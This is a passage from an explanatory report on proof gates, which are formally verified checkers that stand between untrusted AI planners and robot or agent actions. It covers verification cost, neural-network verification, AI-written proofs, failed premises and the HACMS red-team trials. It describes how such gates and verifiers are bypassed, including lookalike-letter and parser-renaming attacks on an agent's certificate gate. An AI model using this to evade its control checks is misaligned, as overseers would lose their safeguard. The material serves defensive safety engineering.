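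The legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 12.5 seconds of planning for each push, so speed was not the main obstacle to using the law in this system.

### Evidence for every fact

*Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) addresses AI agents that act on false facts when using browsers, email and documents. An agent may misread a web page, conclude that a payment request is genuine, and send money without anyone having told it to break a rule. In the paper's design, the model that proposes an action can't certify the facts that would justify it. Each type of action has a list of required facts, and separate programs must issue a certificate for each fact. Before the agent clicks a button, for example, certificates must show that the button exists, fits the task and comes from a safe source.

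For the cup, this would mean that the evidence that the water is cool has to come from a thermometer rather than the language model. Similarly, the car's controller in certified control has to submit signed sensor readings.

Zhang and colleagues proved a limit on the probability that an unsupported claim gets an action approved. It is at most

*δ*_schema + *δ*_impl + Σ*ε*_p

where *δ*_schema is the chance that the list omits a necessary fact, *δ*_impl is the chance that a software flaw lets the action bypass the gate, and *ε*_p is the chance that a verifier wrongly certifies an unsupported fact *p*. Suppose a handover requires evidence that the cup is cool and the recipient is an adult, and neither is true. If the verifiers wrongly certify these facts 2% and 1% of the time, the list is incomplete 3% of the time and the software fails 0.1% of the time, the limit is 6.1%.

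A separate theorem shows that the gate allows an action only if it has accepted a certificate for every fact on the list. Zhang and colleagues write that this "does not establish robustness of the deployed verifier stack". The verifiers can accept false evidence even when the gate works as the theorem describes.

In the researchers' tests, the gate's security depended heavily on the verifiers. At first, 15% of 1,500 attacks got past the gate, but after they made four fixes to the verifiers, none of 1,700 did. When they removed the fix for lookalike letters, every attack of that type succeeded. In another test, the attacker could rename or delete the data fields that one parser relied on, and 428 of 600 attacks succeeded.

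Listing the required facts was also difficult. Experts identified 50 facts for 12 software tools, and GPT-5.4's first attempt matched only 46% of them exactly, or 88% under a looser comparison. The list became complete only after further attacks exposed omissions and an expert approved the result. Zhang and colleagues haven't tested the method on robots. Their lists cover five actions (clicking, typing, opening a link, sending, and extracting data), each with three or four required facts.

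## What verification costs

A proof gate adds four kinds of work. Engineers have to verify the checker, and they have to repair its proofs when they fix it. The gate in *Hallucination as Exploit*, for example, needed four fixes to its verifiers before it blocked every attack in the main test. If those verifiers had been formally verified, each fix would also have required repairing the proofs. Some designs need proofs about the controller too, such as a proof that a neural network never commands more than a certain force. And while the robot works, its computers have to produce and check evidence for each action.

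### Twenty person-years for a kernel

The usual benchmark for the effort of verifying software is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Its developers proved that its C code behaves as its specification describes. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, gives its size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The original proof covered 7,500 of the C lines and was 200,000 lines long, about 27 lines of proof for each line of code.

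Published totals for the seL4 work differ because they count different things. Trustworthy Systems puts the whole project at about 25 person-years, including design and documentation, while Jackson and colleagues cite 25 to 30. The proof alone took about 20, nine for tools and libraries and 11 for seL4 itself. Designing and writing the kernel took only 2.2 person-years, a fifth of the time spent proving it. The developers expected the proof of a similar kernel to take about six person-years, since the tools now exist. The work also uncovered 144 defects in the C code, after student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16.

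At seL4's rate of 11 person-years for 7,500 lines, the 32-line LiDAR checker in certified control would take two to three person-weeks to verify, and its 2,162-line controller more than three person-years. The real difference in effort is probably larger. The seL4 developers had to prove over 150 invariants, most of them interrelated, and show that every kernel operation preserved them. A checker that reads a list of points and returns yes or no has hardly any invariants to preserve.

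A gate also needs an operating system that stops the planner from overwriting the checker's memory. Bohrer and colleagues had to assume this protection, but a robot maker could use seL4 to provide it without redoing seL4's proof.

Jackson and colleagues compare NASA's flight software, which costs more than $1,000 a line, with conventional software, which costs $10 to $50. NASA's figure is for a rigorous process without formal proof. *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the seL4 team, says the seL4 kernel cost two to three times as much as comparable low-assurance software. The post attributes the high cost of verification mainly to labour, because people wrote almost all of the proof by hand.

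### What a change costs

The seL4 developers added a system call that combined several existing ones. It took a day to design and write, and less than a week to verify. Adding interrupts, memory page tables and separate address spaces required one and a half to two person-years of new proof. A third change, a single-use permission to reply to a message, affected less than 5% of the code but took about one person-year to verify, because it broke assumptions that many other proofs relied on.

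How much verification work a change to the robot requires also depends on what the proofs assume. With Mitsch and colleagues' theorems, a new planner or better brakes need no new proof. Mounting an arm that reaches beyond the robot's base means proving a new rule, because the distance to an obstacle no longer depends only on where the base is. If the guarantee depends on a neural network's own behaviour, every retraining means verifying the network again.

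### Checking every case

A computer can prove a safety property without human help if the system is small enough to check every case. Tesseract Academy's *The gate you can trust*, a self-published demonstration, does this for two robots on a 3-by-3 grid with a shared battery and one hazardous cell. The robots must never share a cell, enter the hazard or use more charge than the battery holds. An untrusted program proposes a move for both robots and states where they would end up. A 31-line checker computes the result independently, compares it with the program's claim and tests the three rules.

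In this model, the robots can reach 96 states and have 1,176 possible moves from them. The checker blocked all 672 unsafe moves and admitted all 504 safe ones. This result is modest because the checker applies the same three rules that define a safe move, so trying every case mainly confirms that the code has no errors. The demonstration does not include a machine-checked proof of the checker, and Tesseract Academy acknowledges that large systems would need a different method.

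The number of cases grows very quickly. Two robots have 8 × 7 = 56 ways to occupy the eight safe cells. Ten distinguishable robots on a 10-by-10 grid have

100 × 99 × … × 91 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁹

arrangements. At the demonstration's speed of 0.36 microseconds per check, a single check of each arrangement would take about 700,000 years. If every robot can stay put or move in four directions, each arrangement also allows up to 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, combined moves. Computer scientists call this growth state explosion.

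State explosion greatly increases the computation needed to prove a property of all situations in advance, but it doesn't slow down a gate that checks only the next move. For ten robots, the checker would compare 45 pairs of positions and test a few other conditions, which any small processor can do almost instantly.

### Leaving out detail

Abstraction avoids enumerating every arrangement by dropping details that aren't needed to prove the safety property. A collision involves two robots, so a verifier can check one pair and assume that the other eight might do anything. If all the robots follow the same rules, a proof for one pair covers every pair, and the verifier has only 100 × 99 = 9,900 arrangements to check.

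The smaller model is less precise. If a third robot always stands between two others, the verifier reports a collision that can't happen, because the pair model leaves out the third robot. Checking pairs also doesn't help with the shared battery, because its charge depends on what all ten robots do.

A real robot's position and speed vary continuously, so even one robot has infinitely many states. Reachable sets handle this by treating a whole region of states at once, but they lose precision when the region doesn't match the shapes that the software can store. Suppose the software stores only upright boxes, and the true region is a square that turns by 45 degrees at each step. The smallest upright box around the turned square has twice its area. The next step starts from that larger box and doubles the area again, so after ten steps the box has 1,024 times the area of the true region, which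 never grew. A gate using this box would refuse many safe movements.

Software can use shapes that turn with the region, but these take more computation. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trade-off among verification tools. Some handle large systems but only simple motion, while others handle complicated motion but lose precision over longer periods. Symbolic proofs like those of Mitsch and colleagues have neither limit, but usually need an expert to guide them.

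Online verification suits the tools that work over short periods, because the gate only has to follow the robot until it has stopped.

### Verifying a neural network

A neural network is much harder to verify than a short checker. Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive (on) and zero otherwise (off). Once you know which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off.

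Verifiers calculate limits on each unit's output to rule out many combinations at once. For example, a tiny network might compute ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) for *x* between −1 and 1. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so a quick calculation shows only that the sum is at most 2. If the verifier handles positive and negative *x* separately, one of the units is always off, so the verifier can prove the correct limit of 1. Each split makes the limits tighter but doubles the number of cases, and a large network may need a great many splits.

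In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input makes a ReLU network violate a property is NP-complete. A method that ran in polynomial time on every network would therefore prove that P equals NP.

A neural network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose one of the puzzle's conditions is "*a* or *b* or not *c*", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) outputs 1 if the condition is false and 0 if it is true. With one such unit for each condition, the outputs add up to zero exactly when the puzzle is solved. A few more units can reject inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. A verifier that could always tell quickly whether the sum can reach zero could therefore tell just as quickly whether any such puzzle has a solution. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes 100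 such networks, which help catch faulty verifiers because the organisers know the answers in advance.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and verifiers do well on many practical networks. The competition's winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The average time limit per task ranged from 20 seconds to 20 minutes, depending on the set of tasks.

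| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simplified quadrotor drone | 275 | A stability condition holds throughout part of the state space |
| Safety certificates for simple control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | Two safety conditions hold in every state within set bounds |
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice meets a rule over a range of flight conditions |
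| Classifiers for indoor images | 466,000 to 7.4 million | The label stays the same when the camera moves very slightly |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when one or more pixels change slightly |

The 94% figure doesn't apply to robot controllers in general, because the entrants proposed many of the tasks and voted on which to include in the main track. The properties being verified also become narrower as the networks grow. For a small controller, a verifier can cover a whole region of positions and speeds, but the tasks for indoor images involve camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre, which is less than a moving robot would vibrate. A proof that a label stays the same also doesn't show that the label is right.

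A vision-language-action model usually has billions of parameters, far more than any network in the competition. Wilkinson and colleagues' filter avoids this difficulty by checking only the model's movements.

Using a network verifier also adds a large program to the trusted base. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check. The competition's organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues want to eventually require verifiers to supply proofs with their claims, so that a separate checker could confirm them.

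### How delay becomes distance

A robot keeps moving while its computer produces or checks evidence. Mitsch and colleagues' clearance condition converts this delay into distance by assuming that the robot may accelerate until its next decision. The table applies their formulas to the earlier example robot, which is driving at 1.5 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and accelerates at up to 1 m/s².

| Longest time between decisions | Clearance from a fixed obstacle | Clearance from a person walking at 1.5 m/s |
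|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 0.59 m | 1.73 m |
| 0.1 s | 0.80 m | 2.15 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.88 m | 4.13 m |
| 1 s | 3.56 m | 6.94 m |

If checking lengthens the interval between decisions from 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, the robot needs more than twice as much room in front of a wall. With only 0.80 m available, it would have to slow to about 0.7 m/s. Deciding more than ten times a second helps much less, because at that rate most of the clearance is braking distance.

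Checking the evidence is seldom the slow part. The grid checker takes 0.36 microseconds, during which this robot would move about 0.0005 millimetres. Producing the evidence can take far longer, up to 15 seconds for GeoDiff's routes through doorways.

Pek and Althoff's car verifies the next piece of its route while it drives the current one, so it doesn't have to wait for most of the verification. Verifying early means the gate has to predict further ahead and keep a larger area clear around each person.

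The clearance also has to allow for the longest delay, which may be much longer than the average. Suppose a check normally takes 20 milliseconds but occasionally takes half a second. The engineer can require 1.88 m of clearance at all times, or set a deadline of 0.1 seconds and treat a late answer as a refusal. A robot that makes ten checks a second makes 288,000 in an eight-hour shift. If one in 10,000 is late, the deadline causes about 29 false stops per shift.

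### Proofs written by AI

Language models could reduce the work of writing proofs, and nobody has to trust the models, because a proof checker rejects a faulty proof whether a person or a model wrote it.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) measures how well language models write code from a formal specification, along with a proof that the code meets it. Together, the models solved 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, counting a problem as solved if at least one model succeeded. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best single model, GPT-5, solved 31% in Verus and 18% in Lean.

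Dafny and Verus pass much of the reasoning to an automatic solver, while Lean usually needs more of the proof spelled out. Lean's score is lower, but its trusted base is smaller because the user doesn't have to trust the solver.

These results come from models available in 2025 and probably understate what the best models of late 2026 can do. On an earlier, easier task, in which the model only adds the proof to an existing Dafny program, success rose from 68% to 96% in just over a year. Models still do worse on software proofs than on mathematics. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), leading systems prove more than 90% of a standard set of olympiad problems.

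The vericoding problems typically need fewer than 100 lines of code. Most software is longer, but the checkers in certified control and the grid demonstration have only 32 and 31 lines, respectively. AI can therefore plausibly write such a checker and prove it correct if a person supplies the specification.

Large systems are harder to verify because their proofs depend on thousands of earlier definitions and results. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model, AutoReal-Prover, on existing seL4 proofs. It proved 51.7% of 660 theorems whose proofs had been held back from training. GPT-4 achieved the best earlier result, 27.1%, on a different selection of 340 theorems, so the figures are only roughly comparable. AutoReal-Prover writes each proof in one go. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software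 Verification* (2026) describes an alternative in which a model generates proofs one step at a time and fixed rules repair faulty steps.

AutoReal-Prover's success rate doesn't mean AI could have done half of the original 20 person-years of work. People had already designed the kernel, written its specification, chosen the theorems and proved the supporting results that the model received with each task. The theorems it failed to prove may also be the ones that take people longest.

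AI is also making the verification tools themselves easier to build. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a neural network verifier, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 tasks with no answer counted as incorrect. This is good evidence that it works, but nobody has proved it correct.

Ammann writes in ARIA's May 2026 thesis that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size, and she expects AI to change this. She argues that trust will then depend more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to understand and audit carefully. For the warehouse robot, someone still has to decide what counts as a clear floor and measure how hard the robot brakes, even if AI writes the proof faster.

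### AI-written proofs about physical systems

Most of this work concerns software or pure mathematics, but Kabra and colleagues applied GPT-5 to physical control. Their theorem prover was KeYmaera X, which Mitsch and colleagues also used for their ground-robot proofs. GPT-5 analyses the model of the system and proposes a proof. KeYmaera X runs the proof and reports where it fails. GPT-5 then summarises the lessons from the failure and tries again.

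The researchers tested this on five difficult models, including a train with air brakes, a chemical reaction and the cooling system of a nuclear power plant. KeYmaera X's own automation proved none of them. GPT-5 proved two when it received the full record of its earlier attempts, and all five when it received a summary instead. Each success took at most eight runs and $24 in GPT-5 fees. A human expert had needed three days to prove one of the models.

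Another of the five shows why symbolic proofs are worth the effort. A forest department must keep predators and prey above minimum numbers. It can add animals from time to time, but it doesn't know when the next opportunity will come. The proof uses the fact that if the department raises both populations to the point where births and deaths balance, they stay there however long the wait. A tool that calculates reachable sets would have to follow the populations forward in time, and the goal for a similar model in a 2025 competition was to cover only 3.64 units of time.

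Kabra and colleagues also removed some of the starting assumptions from each model and had the software work out which control choices are safe. The software succeeded on four of the five models. This task is closer to designing a gate because it produces a condition that a runtime monitor can test, like the clearance condition for the ground robot.

The theorems are about mathematical models of five systems, none of which is a robot. An engineer would still have to write the model and show that it fits the machine. Five examples are also too few to give a reliable success rate. *BarrierBench* (2025) is a larger test in which an AI model must find a barrier function for each of 100 dynamical systems and, for 68 of them, also design the controller.

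## What every proof takes for granted

Every proof starts from assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, whether an engineer or GPT-5 writes it. A proof gate therefore guarantees only that, if the sensors, world model, safety property, checker, hardware and fallback are all correct, the harm cannot occur.

If the harm occurs, at least one of these six premises was false, so an investigator knows where to look. A false premise doesn't always lead to harm, because the planner may happen to choose a safe movement anyway.

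### How each premise can fail

Suppose the warehouse robot measures the clear floor with laser pulses. Most of the light goes through a clean glass door, so the sensor may report 5 m of clear floor when the glass is 0.6 m away. Mitsch and colleagues' error bounds cover small measurement errors but not one of 4.4 m. An ultrasonic sensor would detect the door because glass reflects sound. If the robot has both sensors and the gate uses the shorter reading, the proof requires only one of them to be right.

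The world model can be wrong about braking on a ramp as well as on a wet floor. On a ramp that drops 1 m in every 10, gravity cuts the robot's deceleration from 1.6 to about 0.62 m/s². From 1.0 m/s, the robot then needs about 1.05 m to stop, so it hits anything 0.8 m ahead. ModelPlex's test on movement might detect the weaker braking too late, so the engineer could instead assume the weakest braking on any ramp in the building. This is safer, but with 0.8 m of clear floor it lowers the robot's top speed from 1.04 to 0.72 m/s, even on level ground.

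A learned world model can fail in ways that are harder to find. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot approaching a hidden obstacle. The robot's software loses track of the obstacle and predicts a clear path, the planner chooses that path, and a delay leaves too little time to stop. The paper also warns that a model trained to predict what matters for a task may leave out facts that matter for safety. Testers would therefore have to check whether the model keeps track of hidden obstacles, as well as its average accuracy.

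The safety property can be the wrong rule. Suppose the robot carries a pipe that sticks out 0.6 m beyond its front bumper, but the rule measures clearance from the bumper. At 1.0 m/s, the gate may wait until a person is 0.76 m from the bumper before it blocks further motion. The pipe hits the person before the brakes engage, even though the bumper later stops where predicted. Designers can look for such gaps by listing accidents that the rule should prevent and checking whether the gate would block the motion that leads to each one.

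A correct checker can receive the wrong input. If an update makes the distance sensor report centimetres and the checker still treats its readings as metres, a box 0.6 m away appears to be 60 m away. A daily test would catch this. If the robot's charging dock faces a wall 0.5 m away, the robot can lock its motors, request 1.2 m/s and confirm that the gate blocks the request.

A hardware fault can also let the robot move after the system refuses a command. An overload may weld together the contacts of a relay that cuts power to the motors, and then the current keeps flowing. A second relay in series guards against this if the robot regularly tests both.

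The fallback must be available and safe whenever the gate refuses a command. Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, calls a set of rules viable if it always leaves the agent a permitted action, whatever the agent perceives next. A rule that forbids stopping on a railway crossing isn't viable for a robot that may have to stop there for an obstacle. The gate could keep the robot off the crossing until there is reliably enough clear space on the far side.

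### Adding up the failures

Define a hazard as a situation in which the gate should refuse a command. The gate can miss a hazard only if at least one premise fails, so the share it misses is at most

*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₄ + *p*₅ + *p*₆

where each *p* is the share of hazards in which one premise fails. Suppose the sensors fail for one hazard in 10,000, the world model for three and the safety property for two, while the checker, hardware and fallback together fail for 0.1. The gate then misses at most 6.1 hazards in 10,000. A perfect checker would hardly change this, because the checker contributes so little to the total.

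The gate also misses at least as many hazards as the sensors do, assuming it has no other source of evidence and no second error happens to stop the robot. If the sensors miss one hazard in 10,000 and every other premise holds, the gate misses that one too, because the checker has no evidence of it. At that rate, a fleet that meets 5,000 hazards a day would have a miss every two days on average. Not every miss would end in a collision, since the planner may avoid the hazard without the gate's help.

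The sum is valid even if the failures aren't independent. If two premises fail together, it counts that hazard twice, so the true total is lower. However, the list of premises must be complete, and every figure must refer to the same hazards in the same conditions. Suppose the laser misses all glass and nothing else. If glass makes up one hazard in 10,000 in a warehouse and one in 50 in an office, moving the robot to the office raises the share of hazards the laser misses from 0.01% to 2%. An attacker who knew about the weakness could raise it further by choosing glass every time.

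*Keep The Future Human*, an online essay on AI policy, says a guarantee should consist of a probability and a reason to believe it. For the sensors, the reason could be a test in which they missed none of about 30,000 representative hazards, which would support the figure of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. A figure for the safety property is much harder to justify, because a designer who didn't think of the pipe when writing the rule would probably leave it out of the test as well.

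### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

There is some evidence about which premises fail in practice, though it comes from computer networks rather than robots. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found by examining three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps copies of data on several computers and has a machine-checked proof that the copies stay consistent.

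| Where the bug lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed that a request would always arrive in one piece, and crashed when it didn't |
| Specification | 2 | One check was always true, so it could never detect an error |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report that any program had passed |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

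Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. The connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools were typically only a few hundred lines, a tiny part of the trusted base. The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for errors in the protocols, the complicated part that the proofs covered, but found none. In four widely used unverified systems, users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users.

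The verification tool packaged with IronFleet accepted every program, even one that asserted a plain falsehood. The package combined a 64-bit proving program with 32-bit libraries, so the proving program crashed. The tool read a message reporting no errors and stopped before it reached the message about the crash. A proof gate could fail the same way if it treated "no violation found" as a pass when the checker had never run. The gate should require an explicit acceptance for the particular command and treat anything else as a refusal.

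Researchers tested specifications by deliberately breaking the program and checking whether verification failed. They changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable its protection against carrying out a request twice, and the altered program still passed. IronFleet's developers replied that their specification was never meant to cover duplicates. A robot maker could run the same test by removing the reaction delay from the gate's stopping calculation and running the proof tools again. If the proof still succeeds, it doesn't protect against that mistake.

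Fonseca and colleagues also built tests for the connecting code, specifications and tools, and these detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Three research prototypes are a small sample, and the study concentrated on source code, so it may understate problems in operating systems and hardware. Still, the results suggest that a team with a verified checker should spend most of its testing time on the code around it. Antithesis, a software-testing company, gives similar advice in *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, which is about the protocol that Verdi uses. The company credits Raft's formal specification with preventing a great many bugs, but says that real systems are only as sound as their programmers' assumptions.

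### Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds on physical guarantees

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that such assumptions make strong guarantees about AI in the physical world unattainable in the near term. He mainly criticized Tegmark and Omohundro's provable contracts and the guaranteed-safe AI framework of Dalrymple and colleagues.

Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology. The software that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 was formally checked for certain internal bugs, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis attributing roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

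Many of the most serious threats involve people, who are much harder to model than a spacecraft. Dickson thinks that proving a new virus harmless would require software to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data, and Google's scan of one-millionth of a human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes.

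He expects AI to help more with proving theorems than with building these models or collecting the data. Even with a proof, somebody must keep inspecting the machine to make sure it matches the one the proof describes.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, makes a related case in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He wants formal verification to be one of several methods, but he thinks many papers claim too much for it. He considers neural networks far too large to verify, and says a proof that treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact may not apply to the real network. Checking the network's outputs against a world model still requires somebody to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen.

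Both arguments are strong against a promise that a robot will never harm anyone, but much weaker against a stopping rule. The warehouse robot takes less than a second to stop from 1.0 m/s, so its gate needs only safe limits on the speed, clear distance, delay and braking, not a prediction of years of biology. Dickson himself allows for guarantees about rough approximations over short periods, and he expects proofs about cars' approximate world models to save lives.

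Moving the difficulty is also useful if it makes the problem easier. An engineer can measure a delay and a braking rate, but can't inspect billions of parameters in a planner. The problem gets no easier for a rule such as "no harm to people", because the world model would have to include human bodies and behaviour. Hatfield-Dodds's threat modelling is necessary in either case, because someone has to think of the glass door and the pipe.

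### Omohundro's replies

Omohundro agrees with most of Dickson's specific points but not with his conclusion. Critics often point out that no procedure can verify every possible program. Omohundro answers that nobody needs one, because engineers can design systems to be easy to verify.

Jilk drew a similar distinction in 2016. He proved that no procedure can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will always obey a given set of rules. This follows from Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide a non-trivial property of what other programs compute. But Jilk considers a gate of this kind, which he calls a "governor", fairly easy to build and verify if a computer can decide whether a single action obeys the rules.

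Dickson had assumed that a proof about a virus would require a long simulation. Omohundro replied that a proof can sometimes replace a simulation. For a weight on a frictionless spring, the sum

*mv*²/2 + *kx*²/2

never changes, where *m* is the mass, *v* its speed, *k* the stiffness of the spring and *x* the stretch. If a 2 kg weight starts at rest with a 50 N/m spring stretched by 0.1 m, the sum is 0.25 joules, so the weight can never exceed 0.5 m/s. Nobody has to follow its motion to know this. The braking invariant in Mitsch and colleagues' proof works in the same way. Nobody has found a comparable invariant for a virus in a human body, however, so the reply helps with motion more than with biology.

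Omohundro also argued that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday phenomena. Another participant in the discussion objected that nobody can derive most large-scale behaviour from that theory, so engineers rely on measurements. The objection is more useful for designing a gate, because an engineer who wants to know how well rubber tyres grip wet concrete will test the tyres.

His most relevant reply to the critics of proof gates is a comment on David Manheim's 2024 essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*. He writes that if people can choose "precise coarse safety criteria", formal gatekeepers between the AI and the actuators can enforce them. A speed or distance rule fits this description well, since it is precise enough to check but too coarse to cover most of what the robot does. The gate enforces only the criteria, so someone still has to show that they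 prevent the harm.

### Manheim's self-driving car

In his essay, Manheim deliberately claims only that a self-driving car could have a provable limit on its risk of causing a crash. To prove this limit, he would combine a verified kernel to run the car's software, measured failure rates for its sensors, and simple verified code to keep the AI driver within the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

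Manheim first wrote that if all cars followed the RSS rules, they would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong. A commenter objected that a road might be more slippery than the car estimated, that the software might misread the road layout even if every sensor worked, and that real pedestrians don't follow RSS. Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and listed exceptions, including pedestrians who jump out in front of the car.

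*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) includes rules for pedestrians. Manheim quotes one that requires a car on a residential street to always be able to brake without coming within 50 cm of a pedestrian. The rule depends on assumptions about how the pedestrian moves, so a child who runs out faster than expected may still be hit.

The words "modulo assumptions", meaning "apart from the assumptions", came from a suggestion by the computer scientist Tom Dietterich. He argued that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because the car would need an exact measure of its uncertainty about things it had never encountered, such as a new kind of scooter. He proposed stating the assumptions explicitly and measuring progress by how much researchers can reduce them. Manheim agreed that open-world safety can't be proved in general, but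 he did not agree that this defeats his narrower claim.

Another commenter expected the gate either to restrict the car too much to drive well or to allow actions that nobody could prove safe. Pek and Althoff's gate did better, rarely refusing a movement in recorded traffic. But it relied on the perception software and on drivers obeying the law, so it supports Manheim's claim only if those assumptions hold.

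It can also be difficult to say what "caused" an accident. If a lorry spills oil and a car skids on it, the lorry driver may be at fault. If the car skids on ice, the fault may lie with the city for not salting the road, or with the car for driving too fast. RSS assigns blame by fixed mathematical definitions, but a court or an injured pedestrian may not accept them.

### Can anyone specify harm?

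Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, uses information theory to argue that every specification of an ambiguous idea such as "harm" must be incomplete. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) treats a formal specification as a program that decides whether other programs comply, and reports a conjecture that the specifications for many tasks would need more than a million lines. If so, they would be almost as hard for people to audit as the AI itself.

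*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a complete rule might have to list exponentially many unacceptable behaviours. If 30 yes-or-no facts could each affect whether handing over an object is harmful, there would be about a billion combinations. General rules would cover many of them, but the designer would have to find the exceptions.

The paper proposes blocking an action if, on any plausible reading of the rule, the probability of violating it exceeds a threshold. Suppose a robot is about to hand someone a kitchen knife. On one reading of "don't harm anyone", only injuries during the handover count, and their probability is 0.1%. On another, later accidents with the knife also count, and the probability rises to 2%. A threshold of 1% would therefore block the handover. This is more cautious than relying on a single reading, but someone still has to list the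 readings and justify the probabilities.

Harm can also depend on things far from the robot, so a proof of general harmlessness would have to cover everything the action might affect. A proof can show that the robot will set a parcel down gently, but not that nobody will react badly to the food inside. One participant in the debate over Dickson's essay made the same point about software. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but not that its ordinary messages will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's server.

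An incomplete rule is not always dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the danger of an omission depends on the task, the environment and the actions available. The warehouse robot's rule leaves out burns, which is harmless as long as the robot has no arm and carries nothing hot. If someone adds an arm and a kettle, the same omission can let the robot burn people.

Designers can therefore make an incomplete rule safer by limiting what the robot can do. Young favours physically enforced limits that don't depend on the state of the software. For example, if the motors of a 20 kg cart can't drive it faster than 0.3 m/s, its kinetic energy on a level floor stays below about 0.9 joules, whatever the planner commands. The cart could still exceed that speed by rolling down a ramp.

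## Whether gates catch real hazards

A proof gate is harder to test than a speed cap on a cart, which anyone can check by measuring the cart's speed on a level floor. The gate matters only in dangerous situations, which are rare and difficult to stage.

Good evidence would meet four conditions. Someone other than the designer would choose the hazards, so that the test could include dangers the designer overlooked, such as the protruding pipe. The testers would count both false passes and false stops. They would also run the machine without the gate to find out how often it acts unsafely on its own. Finally, they would test the machine during its ordinary work, with dirty sensors and people in a hurry. None of the evidence below meets all four.

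### Hackers against a verified helicopter

DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran the HACMS programme to find out whether formally verified software could stop hackers from taking over vehicles. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the work on a small open-source quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter, which can also carry two pilots. DARPA staff helped write this account, so it isn't independent.

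Before the researchers changed anything, a red team of professional hackers spent six weeks attacking the vehicles, with full access to the documentation and source code. They found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. For example, they could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves.

The researchers then produced about 80,000 lines of new quadcopter software and proved three properties. The software never reads or writes memory improperly, which rules out many common attacks. It discards any message that is malformed or doesn't come from an authenticated sender. And if a genuine, well-formed message reaches the quadcopter, the motor controller eventually acts on it. This last property is almost the opposite of a proof gate, because it guarantees that the motor controller will eventually act on an authorised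 operator's command even if the command would crash the quadcopter.

The red team attacked the new version by radio for another six weeks and couldn't break in. The next test was closer to a gate sharing a computer with an untrusted planner. The researchers used the seL4 kernel to divide the quadcopter's mission computer into two partitions. One held the verified, security-critical code, and the other held Linux and an unverified vision program. Boeing set up the helicopter's software similarly. DARPA gave the red team administrator access to the Linux side, so they could run any code there. After six weeks they hadn't escaped from that partition or disrupted the flight of either aircraft. In one test they attacked from inside the quadcopter while it was flying. They destroyed the vision program, but the flight-critical functions continued to work.

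In the last phase, the helicopter received a geofence monitor, which is much more like a proof gate. The monitor overrides other software if the helicopter is about to leave a permitted area. The researchers proved that the monitor's code meets its specification, and seL4 protects it from tampering. In the final demonstration, neither malware loaded by a disloyal maintenance worker nor malware preinstalled on a camera could make the helicopter leave the permitted area.

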